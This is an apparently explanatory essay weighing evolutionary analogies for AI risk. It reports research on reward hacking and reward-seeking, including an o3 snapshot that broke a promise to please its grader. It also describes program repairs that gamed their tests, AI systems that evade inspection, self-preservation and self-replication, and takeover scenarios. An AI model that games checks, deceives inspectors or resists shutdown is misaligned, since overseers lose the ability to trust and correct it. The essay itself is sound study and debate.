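A powerful group need not be disastrous for a weaker one if their goals don't conflict. Mountain gorillas have recovered to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect them, though the gorillas have no say in whether that protection continues. Instrumental convergence is the idea that even agents with very different final goals could want the same things, such as land, energy and computers. This could bring AI systems into conflict with humans, as people came into conflict with orangutans over forest.

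The comparison with gorillas omits that people can design AI systems, choose what they learn and test them before giving them tools. Gorillas did none of this with humans. The second and third steps of Ngo's argument therefore need evidence about how AI systems are built and trained, which the comparison cannot provide.

### Whether AI systems pursue goals in this way

When Quanta Magazine asked Hinton in 2026 whether Anthropic's model Claude had a survival instinct, he argued that an intelligent agent will work out that it must survive. The magazine then put his argument to Melanie Mitchell, who called it very old and said it rests on a mistaken assumption about intelligence. A person who goes to get someone a cup of coffee does not first gather the world's resources or make sure that nobody can interfere. Mitchell says that people who imagine AI pursuing one goal whatever the consequences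 are really describing large corporations, an idea she takes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang.

The shutdown calculation can explain the behavior of the person in Mitchell's example. Interruption is unlikely, preventing it would take a lot of effort, and the person cares about many things besides coffee. People still take easy precautions, such as looking before they cross the road. Her example is therefore good evidence against predictions of unlimited power-seeking, but weaker evidence that an AI agent would never protect itself. Corporations also fit her view poorly, since they have no evolved fear of death and still fight attempts to close them down. But the people who run them did evolve, and they have jobs and money to lose.

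Drexler says in *The Resource Frame* that many discussions of instrumental convergence leave out its main condition, that a system must act on final goals and not merely reason about them. A language model can explain why a chess robot should guard its off switch without doing anything to guard its own. When a user asks it for a plan, the goal comes from the user, and the next user may supply a different one. Hinton's answer goes from what an agent would realise to what it would do, which follows only if the agent meets Drexler's condition.

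Agents that work on long tasks may meet the condition for as long as the task lasts. An agent working on a week-long software project must keep finding ways around missing files, broken programs and refused requests. It could treat a shutdown order as one more obstacle unless it has learned in training to respond to such orders differently.

In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, Boudry argues that AI will not develop a self-preservation instinct unless people let it evolve by blind natural selection. The title refers to the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which learns that the crew plans to disconnect it and starts killing them. HAL says it is afraid as the surviving astronaut removes its memory, but earlier it gives him a different reason for its actions, saying that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Boudry may well be right that real AI systems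 will not have HAL's fear, but a system without fear could still put its mission above the lives of its crew if training had given it that priority.

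## The view that human evolution warns against trusting trained goals

A neural network gets any priorities it has from training, since developers don't write them in. Some writers on AI risk use human evolution to warn how badly this can go. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproduction but produced minds that want many other things. They don't claim that AI systems will inherit animal drives.

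### Squirrels, sugar and contraception

The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies AI risk. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins by discussing squirrels.

Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter and mate in spring, so selection produced squirrels that want to hide nuts. In principle, a squirrel could hide nuts because it wanted descendants and knew it would need food in January. But that would take a brain that understands winter, hunger and mating, and the ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters before they had one. The instinct is crude. In the few studies on the question, squirrels left more than 70% of what they hid unrecovered. Beavers have a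 similar instinct to plug holes when they hear running water, and they ignore visible leaks that people have made silent.

Yudkowsky and Soares think human desires began the same way. Sweetness was a good sign of nutrition when sweet food meant ripe fruit, and evolution could attach pleasure to a taste more easily than to the concept of nutrition. Sweetness became a proxy, meaning it stood in for the real target because the two usually went together. Now that people can manufacture sweets, the tastiest food is often bad for them.

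Contraception is the more striking case. The desire for sex once led reliably to children. People kept the desire after they invented contraception, and most now live in countries where women have too few children to keep the population steady. Evolved desires still lead to reproduction, since there are about eight billion humans and most adults have children, but hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible.

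Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent likewise strengthens whichever mechanisms most easily improve a model's behaviour on the developers' measures, whether or not the developers intended them. In their example, training often rewarded models for flattering users, and some chatbots kept flattering people who were losing touch with reality. Ratings alone cannot show whether a model aims to help people or to win their approval, because both aims fit the same data. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence trained this way to want things that seem pointless to humans, and to cause human extinction as a side effect of getting them.

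Human evolution supports only part of this argument. It shows that selection can instil proxies, and that pursuing a proxy can stop serving its original target when circumstances change. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that gradient descent resembles evolution in this respect, and that developers will overlook the wrong goals or fail to fix them. To conclude that the result would be extinction, they also need something like instrumental convergence, since an AI system with a strange goal that required few resources would threaten nobody.

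### Two ways to miss a target

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, so people who say it missed a target have to imagine the target. The essay accepts that a careful writer can repair the argument by comparing evolution to a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The repaired argument is that humans do not want to minimise the loss that shaped them, so AI systems will not want to minimise theirs.

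That conclusion isn't alarming by itself, because developers don't want a chatbot whose goal is to lower its prediction error. They want it to be helpful and honest, and they choose a measure they hope will produce this. A model could go wrong by learning goals other than the measure, as people who use contraception have goals other than reproduction. It could also go wrong by learning to pursue the measure itself at the expense of what the developers wanted. Human evolution is a poor guide to this second danger, because so few people try to have as many descendants as possible.

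### The genome bottleneck

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, thinks the comparison matches up the wrong things. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes an AI that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm processes the screen image and chooses moves, while an outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it plays better. In human history, the inner algorithm runs in the brain and the outer one is natural selection.

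But the brain's algorithm also learns. A newborn can't speak or plan a week ahead, and natural selection doesn't edit the child's brain as it grows up. Byrnes therefore compares training to a human lifetime of learning, and evolution to people inventing learning algorithms. Unlike natural selection, those people write their algorithms deliberately and understand how they work.

The human genome is too small to specify what an adult knows, a limit called the genome bottleneck, so evolution had to leave much to learning. An adult brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, while one set of human DNA holds 6.2 billion bits, or about one bit for every 16,000 connections. Genes can specify the brain's general layout, the rules by which experience changes its connections, and reward circuits that respond to events such as sugar on the tongue. Gradient descent has no equivalent bottleneck,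 because it adjusts a model's weights directly.

The bottleneck also restricts which goals evolution could instil. Taste receptors are in much the same place in everyone, so genes can connect them to pleasure. People have to learn the idea of having descendants, and each brain probably represents it differently, so genes have no obvious way to attach a desire to it. Developers are better placed because pretraining gives a model a concept of helpfulness before reinforcement learning starts, and they can then reward behaviour that fits it. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the human sweet tooth by saying that our ancestors had to eat before they were clever, but a language model learns a great deal before anyone rewards it for helping.

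This seriously weakens the comparison with taste buds. But training could still attach a model's goals to the wrong concept, because pretraining also teaches the model what a grader is and how people please one.

### Learning that dies with the learner

The AI researcher Quintin Pope raised a related objection in April 2023 in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, which is mainly about AIs' abilities. Some people had predicted a "sharp left turn", in which training produces an inner learner that then improves much faster than training itself, as human civilisation advanced much faster than human genes changed.

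Pope answers that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. Genes don't carry what an animal learns, so each generation's many billions of learning steps are lost when it dies, and the species keeps only a slight change in its mix of genes. Humans avoided much of this loss once they could pass on knowledge through language and teaching, and their abilities rose sharply. Training a model involves no comparable loss, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step left.

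The same difference affects how goals can be corrected. If someone decides at twenty never to have children, selection can only reduce the number of copies of their genes in later generations, and this matters only to the extent that those genes influenced the decision. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, so selection has had two or three generations to act on its effects. A developer who notices that a model is pursuing the wrong goal can change the rewards and resume training the same day.

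Pope has also disputed the usual explanation of the human taste for sweet food, which is that evolution trained humans in one environment and they went wrong in another. A hunter-gatherer who had never tasted ice cream did not want any, while a modern child who tastes it learns to want more because the reward circuits respond. On this account, learners with the same reward circuits come to want different things after different experiences. An AI developer chooses both the rewards and the experiences.

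### Replies to Pope and Byrnes

Critics of Pope reply that an event can still be evidence after someone has explained it. Every historical case has its own causes, and a forecaster who discarded all the explained ones would have hardly any left. This is fair as a general rule, but how much we can learn about AI from a case depends on whether the same causes are at work in AI. One cause in the human case, the loss of each generation's learning, is absent from AI development.

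Byrnes's preferred comparison provides a stronger reply. Byrnes imagines evolution as an engineer who designed taste and curiosity for people in ancient surroundings. The designs were sensible, but the engineer would be surprised to find people drinking cola, or satisfying their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. The engineer corresponds to AI programmers, and a human lifetime corresponds to training. In this version of the warning, people who write reward rules may not foresee what a capable learner will do with them, whether or not gradient descent resembles natural selection.

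The benefit of being able to inspect and retrain a model depends on what developers can detect. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which models cheat at tasks to get a high score. Like penalties for power-seeking, penalties for cheating that an automatic monitor spots can backfire, by teaching a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

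Hu and colleagues instead let the model learn from the cheating that a monitor catches, but confine that learning to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In their experiments this prevented cheating, including kinds the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors. The method still illustrates how far the developers' position differs from evolution's, since natural selection has no equivalent of collecting a bad habit in one part of a brain and then removing that part.

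Neither side can make its case from the comparison with evolution alone. Pope and Byrnes show that gradient descent differs from evolution, but a process can differ from evolution and still instil the wrong goals. Their argument is reassuring only if developers' extra control is good enough in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on wrong goals surviving that control until a system is too capable for anyone to correct. Experiments on models can test whether training instils goals that developers did not intend.

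### Testing whether a model sides with its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for one such goal, which they call reward-seeking. During reinforcement learning, a model might learn to work out what its grader (the program that scores its answers) rewards and do that, instead of learning to do what its developers intend. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks reward and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

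*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, gives an example in which following the user's request can be told apart from seeking reward. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. Such cases suggest reward-seeking, but a model may recognise that the conflict was staged as a test and answer accordingly.

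The researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed through training. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and textbook pages describing a world in which, say, OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If f is a feature such as single quotation marks, the measure is

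gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and leadership doesn't) − (rate of f when leadership wants f and the grader doesn't)

A model that ignores both has a gap of zero, and one that always obeys the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. The documents described what each party wanted but not how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to raise ability and included no safety training. They used three features of coding style to set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another in pairs, which took 36 separately trained versions of each snapshot. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early snapshots to the late ones. The gaps between the other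 three parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One copy of the model learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing tasks no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

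| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late snapshot recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader runs tests on the code. The snapshot made the promise and broke it. Early and late snapshots differed in the same way in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

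The late snapshot broke the promise about as often before it had learned from any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie, though the table could give that impression. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. The 9% is therefore less comforting than it looks, because the good behaviour could disappear if the model came to think that nobody was grading honesty.

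### How far the result reaches

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. It did worse with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training.

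They also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. On one feature of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour averaged 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the averages were 15 and 2.

The main finding still comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the evidence for a rise was mixed. Training on fake documents may also change a model in ways the researchers did not intend. Since o3 had received no safety training at this stage, the figures don't measure how often a released product breaks promises.

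*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), an outside attempt to repeat the result, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because the documents may have failed to influence it. Olmo's training may also have differed from o3's in a way that affects the result. Either way, the null result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

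Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from Anthropic, whose monitor of internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. But a model can be aware of a grader without siding with it, just as a student can know that an exam is marked and still care about the subject.

### When reward-seeking spreads

If reward-seeking grew during o3's training, something about the training must have favoured it. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a framework for measuring such pressures, which Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces as Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Most arguments about this have so far been qualitative.

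A much simpler calculation than theirs shows how a trait can spread. Suppose a fraction p of a model's answers come from guessing what the grader checks, and these earn a reward with probability r₁, while the rest earn one with probability r₂. If training made each kind of answer more common in proportion to its rewards, the new fraction would be

p′ = p·r₁ / (p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂)

With p = 10%, r₁ = 0.8 and r₂ = 0.4, the fraction rises to 18% after one round and 78% after five. This can happen even if nobody wants the model to guess at the grader. If both kinds of answer earn equal rewards, the fraction stays at 10%.

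The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion. Suppose that each round of rewards doubles the strength of the habit that earned them, and that training lasts 20 rounds. With a single environment, a trick that works only there and a habit of guessing what the grader will reward can both grow in every round, so whichever began stronger stays ahead. If the rounds are split evenly among ten environments, each trick works in only two rounds and grows fourfold, while guessing what the grader will reward works in all 20 and grows about a millionfold.

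In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided that training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability raises the variety needed by roughly the same factor. Varied training penalises a trick that works in only one place, but a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants scores well everywhere. This is awkward for developers, who might hope that more variety would expose a bad proxy.

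Van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on several training pipelines, so the evidence for it goes beyond a toy model. Developers still can't use it to predict how common reward-seeking will be in a given product without measuring that product's training. A real grader may penalise reward-seeking, developers may change the rewards when they see it spreading, and an honest habit of doing what the developers intend also works across environments. The framework is meant to let developers find and remove the pressure behind a bad trait.

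### Whether the warning still needs evolution

The o3 results support the general claim that training can instil a goal its designers did not intend, but the failure differs from the one human evolution illustrates. A squirrel hides nuts without any idea of what natural selection favours. The late o3 snapshot acted on its beliefs about what its training rewarded, so it was more like a squirrel that understood natural selection and schemed to leave descendants, which Yudkowsky and Soares say was too hard for evolution to produce. They also remark that ratings cannot separate being helpful from winning approval. That point, which concerns training data rather than evolution, predicted the result much better than the squirrel comparison did.

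Van der Weij and colleagues' framework is closer to evolutionary theory, since it also concerns why some variants become more common than others. The fraction in the simple calculation above changes exactly as the share of a faster-dividing strain of bacteria does. Gradient descent still doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions, but researchers can use the arithmetic of selection without assuming anything about how human desires arose.

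The evolutionary comparison is therefore no longer needed to show that trained goals can go wrong. The o3 figures would hold even if Pope and Byrnes were right in all their objections. Yudkowsky and Soares still need some reason to think that such goals would persist in far more capable systems and lead them to harm humanity. A model whose goal is a grader's approval might stay manageable while people control the grader, but Højmark and colleagues worry about what it would do when nobody is grading it, or when it could seize control of the grading.

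## The view that natural selection will shape AI as it shaped life

Training shapes one model at a time, but customers, companies and governments decide which of many models spread. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that this wider process is natural selection. He expects it to favour AI systems that gain influence at human expense, even if some developers train theirs well.

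### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, begins by arguing that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. Models vary because an army and an advertising firm want different things from them. Later models resemble earlier ones because developers fine-tune old models, imitate their behaviour, or reuse their designs and data when training new ones from scratch. Some models also spread further than others. Hendrycks compares them to web browsers, whose designs can spread although browsers do not reproduce. People abandoned Internet Explorer as more websites failed to work in it, and Microsoft built its replacement on the technology behind its rival Chrome.

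The pressure comes from competition. Hendrycks imagines companies that check an AI system's work carefully at first, then stop after months without a mistake because checking costs money. They give the system vaguer instructions, then access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose business to those that do. Armies could face even more pressure. Commanders who are certain to lose a war unless they give AI weapons more autonomy may accept a 10% chance of losing control of them. People still choose which systems to use in these scenarios, so the selection is not blind, but competition leaves them little real choice.

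Hendrycks then argues that the winners will tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread their own information at the expense of others. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending to be. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males without understanding the evolutionary advantage, which is that the mother is ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would soon disappear.

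An AI system could likewise gain users by seeming more helpful than it is. A system built into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than a standalone one, so it is more likely to stay in use. And a system willing to break the law when it expects not to be caught has more options than one that always obeys it, so it will sometimes earn more for its owner.

Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. He says an AI system often behaves selfishly when it takes a person's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AI. Such systems are almost certain to spread, but many would pose no threat of takeover. The alarming version of the prediction needs evidence about narrower traits, such as deceiving inspectors or resisting shutdown.

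The argument differs from instrumental convergence because it concerns which systems spread, not what a single agent has reason to do. Hendrycks thinks an AI obsessed with making paperclips, a standard example in the instrumental convergence literature, would do badly against rivals that lack the obsession. But he expects competition to gradually eliminate any value that doesn't help a system spread, including values its designers chose carefully.

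Hendrycks argues that once the conditions for natural selection hold, selection will have some effect on AI, and that its strength depends on how varied AI systems are, how quickly they change and how hard their makers compete. As evidence that competition already harms safety, he cites the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could read. Neural networks replaced such programs because they performed better, although their decisions were much harder to explain. This history is good evidence that buyers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will accept systems that work against them.

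### Whether altruism would protect humans

Natural selection has also produced animals that help one another. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed that night. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations of such behaviour and argues that the mechanisms they describe would lead AI systems to help each other but not humans.

One explanation for cooperation is reciprocity, in which an animal helps others because they are likely to return the favour or because a reputation for helping brings it help later. Hendrycks points out that humans rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer in return. AI systems far more capable than humans might have as little to gain from us. However, this assumes that humans no longer control anything the systems need, and people have a great deal to offer while they own the computers and power stations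 and decide which models to copy.

Kin selection favours helping relatives, as Hamilton's rule describes. Hendrycks remarks that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that nobody would want AI to treat humans as humans treat cows. Hamilton's rule depends on shared copies of the genes behind the helping, not on overall similarity, but his conclusion holds because humans carry no copy of whatever makes an AI system helpful. Helping humans would therefore not spread that trait through kinship.

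Groups of cooperators can also outcompete groups of selfish individuals. This kind of selection favors kindness within a group and hostility between groups. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop and attack outsiders. Hendrycks expects groups made up only of AIs to outcompete groups that mix AIs and humans once humans contribute nothing useful.

More intelligent systems might instead work out what is right and do it. Hendrycks says that anyone who relies on this must assume that reason can discover moral truths, that a system that knew these truths would act on them, and that this would be good for humans. Any of these assumptions could be false. For instance, an AI that aimed to maximise pleasure might conclude that digital minds use space and energy more efficiently than humans and should replace them.

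Humans therefore can't count on AI systems to evolve altruism towards them. But a system may behave well for other reasons, and at present the main one is that people prefer helpful models.

### A simple model of selection among AI systems

The economist Tyler Cowen thought Hendrycks had neglected this preference. He asked in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* why someone who put the probability of doom above 80% had not built a formal model, as evolutionary biologists and economists routinely do. He wanted any such model to include two facts. People copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and most do not want a ruthless assistant. People can also set terms for an AI system, as an employer does for an employee, so that it gains only by serving them.

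A very simple model can include both. Suppose that a fraction p of the AI systems in use are selfish, and that in each round of copying they multiply 1 + s times as fast as the others. The ratio of selfish systems to others then grows by the same factor every round:

p′/(1 − p′) = (1 + s) × p/(1 − p)

With an advantage of 10% (s = 0.1), a selfish variant that starts at 1% of the population makes up half of it after about 48 rounds.

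Now suppose that inspectors remove a fraction d of the selfish systems each round. The growth factor becomes (1 + s)(1 − d), so the selfish variant shrinks if

d > s/(1 + s)

For a 10% advantage, the threshold is about 9%. Inspectors who remove 20% of the variant each round reduce it from 1% of the population to less than 0.3% in ten rounds. Customers who avoid selfish systems have the same effect, and contracts that take away the gains from cheating reduce s. Cowen's two facts can therefore reverse Hendrycks's conclusion, even if human control is far from perfect.

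The model is much less reassuring if some selfish systems are good at passing inspection. Suppose that one selfish system in a hundred hides its behaviour, and that inspectors remove only 2% of these each round while still removing 20% of the other selfish systems. The hidden kind grows by about 8% a round. Over the first 25 rounds, the selfish share of the population falls from 1% to about 0.1%, so inspection seems to be working. The share then rises, reaching half the population by about round 120, when almost all the selfish systems are the hidden kind.

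Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars passed such a test because the company installed software that reduced emissions during official testing and let them rise on the road. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's observation that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people behave well when they might get caught.

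A second inspection that works differently could stop the hidden variant. If it removes 10% of the hidden systems each round, their growth factor falls to 1.1 × 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.97, so their number shrinks. Hendrycks likewise recommends combining several imperfect safeguards with different weaknesses.

The danger also depends on the length of a round. If each round is a new release and releases come every four months, 48 rounds take 16 years, and developers can change course at any point. If AI agents copied themselves every day, 48 rounds would take seven weeks. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become very short once AI systems develop their own successors.

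The model treats each variant as fixed, but developers change their models between rounds. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in support of his argument, allows for this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is a trait, w is the number of successors a model leaves, Δz is the difference between a model and its successors, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the effect of some models leaving more successors than others. The second is the effect of successors differing from their predecessors.

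Suppose two models score 2 and 4 on a test of deceptiveness, and the more deceptive one leaves three successors while the other leaves one. If the successors are exact copies, the average score rises from 3 to 3.5. If developers also retrain every successor so that it scores one point less than its predecessor, the average falls to 2.5. Selection has some effect whenever Lewontin's conditions hold, but developers' deliberate changes can outweigh it.

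### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that the danger of evolvable AI depends on whether humans control selection. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenario, nobody decides, and the variants that do well in an open environment spread. They think this second scenario, in which selection is blind, is the most likely to end in catastrophe.

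Breeding of this kind is already common. The Brighter Side of News lists several examples, including Promptbreeder, which evolves better instructions for language models, and AutoML-Zero, which started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered central ideas of machine learning.

Müller and colleagues think some newer methods are moving towards an ecosystem. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a program from an archive of coding agents, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that humans chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring, so the process is still domestication.

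Boudry is right that humans set the criteria, but breeders do not always get what they want. Adaptive Software's *The artificial life lesson* describes experiments with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, in which humans controlled reproduction throughout. The test for one sorting program checked whether its output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which cannot be out of order. In another experiment, the test compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg produced a program that deleted the file, after which every program got a perfect score.

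Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders will have to judge more complex systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also describe how a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem. A deceptive agent would gain leverage over people, which could help it acquire new abilities, including the ability to replicate with inherited variation. They cite experiments in which models have already copied themselves.

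In an ecosystem, attempts to control organisms become a selection pressure on them. Widespread use of antibiotics, for example, favours resistant bacteria. Likewise, in a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues expect any containment of evolving AI that is less than 100% effective to favour systems that can get around it. They want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works.

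The model above supports the warning but not the claim that containment must be perfect. Containment works if it removes every variant faster than the variant multiplies. Doctors slow the spread of resistance by combining drugs that work in different ways. But containment that could stop today's variants may fail against later ones, so people would have to keep improving it.

Regulators would also need to recognise when a product is moving from one scenario to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking five things:

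- whether the product can copy itself or start new instances
- whether changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- whether it has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting its own instructions
- whether something, such as sales or avoiding detection, favours some variants over others
- whether it can act on the outside world, for example by renting computers

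A product with all five features could evolve even if its underlying model's weights never changed. Rana and Singh therefore want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is. They would also forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision.

### Parasites in Tierra and Avida

Müller and colleagues expect cheating and parasitism in an ecosystem partly because both have arisen in simple digital worlds. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray created more than thirty years ago, short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray gave them no task. The system introduced random errors and deleted programs to make room for new ones.

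Ray's original program had 80 instructions. Programs of about 45 instructions soon appeared that lacked the code for copying themselves and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. These parasites needed less processor time to reproduce but depended on their hosts. The hosts evolved resistance, and then hyperparasites evolved that exploited the parasites. Groups of cooperating programs appeared later, and cheats invaded them.

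Avida, another digital world, gives each program its own protected memory and rewards it for performing logical operations. Researchers have used it to study how parasites and hosts evolve together. A parasite could infect a host only if the two performed at least one operation in common, so hosts benefited from switching to operations that parasites could not yet perform. The parasites then evolved to perform those operations too, and this conflict repeatedly led to more complex programs.

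These experiments are strong evidence that exploitation can arise without anyone intending it, in programs far too simple to have goals. They are much weaker evidence of how an AI product will behave while people control its reproduction. Programs in Tierra could last only by copying themselves, and there were no customers to reward them for being useful. Ray also confined the programs to a simulated computer, so they could not affect anything outside it.

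Boudry points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and Tierra's parasites could not reproduce without hosts. An AI system that relied on people to run its data centres would likewise have a reason to keep them alive, but one that could maintain its own machines would not have that reason. It could also do harm without exploiting anyone. Müller and colleagues give the example of cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to older forms of life.

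### What a major transition is

Müller and colleagues think evolvable AI could mark a major evolutionary transition. Szathmáry and the British biologist John Maynard Smith introduced that term for rare events that changed how evolution itself works. According to Open Forum, there have been seven or eight in nearly four billion years.

Some of these transitions changed how life stores and passes on information. Early organisms probably used RNA both to carry genetic information and to do much of the cell's chemical work. DNA, which is more stable, later took over storing the information, and proteins took over most of the chemical work. Other transitions joined things that had reproduced separately into a larger whole that reproduces as a unit. Single cells evolved into animals in this way, and individual insects evolved into colonies with sterile workers. *Major evolutionary transitions in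 individuality between humans and AI* uses the phrase "transitions in individuality" only for cases that produce a new unit of selection.

Müller and colleagues see early signs of new forms of inheritance in AI, through adapters and merged models, and of teams of agents acting as larger units. But they say two conditions are still missing, because AI systems depend on humans to maintain them and human decisions about deployment still restrict how freely they can evolve. Szathmáry nevertheless warned, in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, that AI might "replace or at least dominate humans" if nobody acts.

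Open Forum's article is more sceptical. It points out that growing complexity and new ways of organising information also occur, on a smaller scale, in ordinary evolution, so they do not show that a major transition has begun. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also thought that the past transitions might easily never have happened and that there might be no more. Their theory helps biologists describe a transition, but it gives no probability that AI will cause one.

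A transition would not necessarily mean replacement. Bacteria are still abundant long after more complex cells appeared, and some of their relatives survive inside those cells.

### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Paul Rainey of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology and Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier consider a transition in which humans and AI combine. They compare the possible outcome to the origin of complex cells, when one microbe came to live inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's usable energy and can no longer live alone. According to heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*, they mention AI's existing influence on whom people choose as partners as an early sign of mutual dependence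 between humans and AI.

Influence alone does not make two things one individual. A mitochondrion normally leaves descendants only if its cell does, so selection favours mitochondria that keep the cell healthy. AI models have no such link with their users. A company copies a popular model whether or not its users have children, and may release many successive replacements within one human generation.

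*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2025) distinguishes centralised AI, which shapes humans but does not reproduce with them, from AI lineages that replicate and form partnerships with people. Today's commercial models are much closer to the first. The earlier article on transitions in individuality explores the second through a scenario in which parents' AI devices pass their software to their children's devices. Families with helpful software might then raise more children, which would spread the software.

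The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* reports that Rainey does not predict such a transition. Selection could act on combinations of humans and AI only if those combinations varied, reproduced and passed on their organisation. These are essentially Lewontin's conditions, applied to the partnership instead of the model.

Hendrycks doubts that a partnership would last. He discusses corals, which shelter algae and receive up to 90% of the organic material the algae produce. Developers might similarly design AI systems that work properly only when humans are doing well. But he expects selection to remove this dependence eventually, because AI systems that did not have to support humans would spread faster. Rainey and Hochberg's proposal instead requires dependence to deepen until neither side can reproduce alone. The mitochondrion stayed in its cell because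 it lost the ability to live elsewhere, so much depends on whether AI systems can do without humans before humans become fully dependent on AI.

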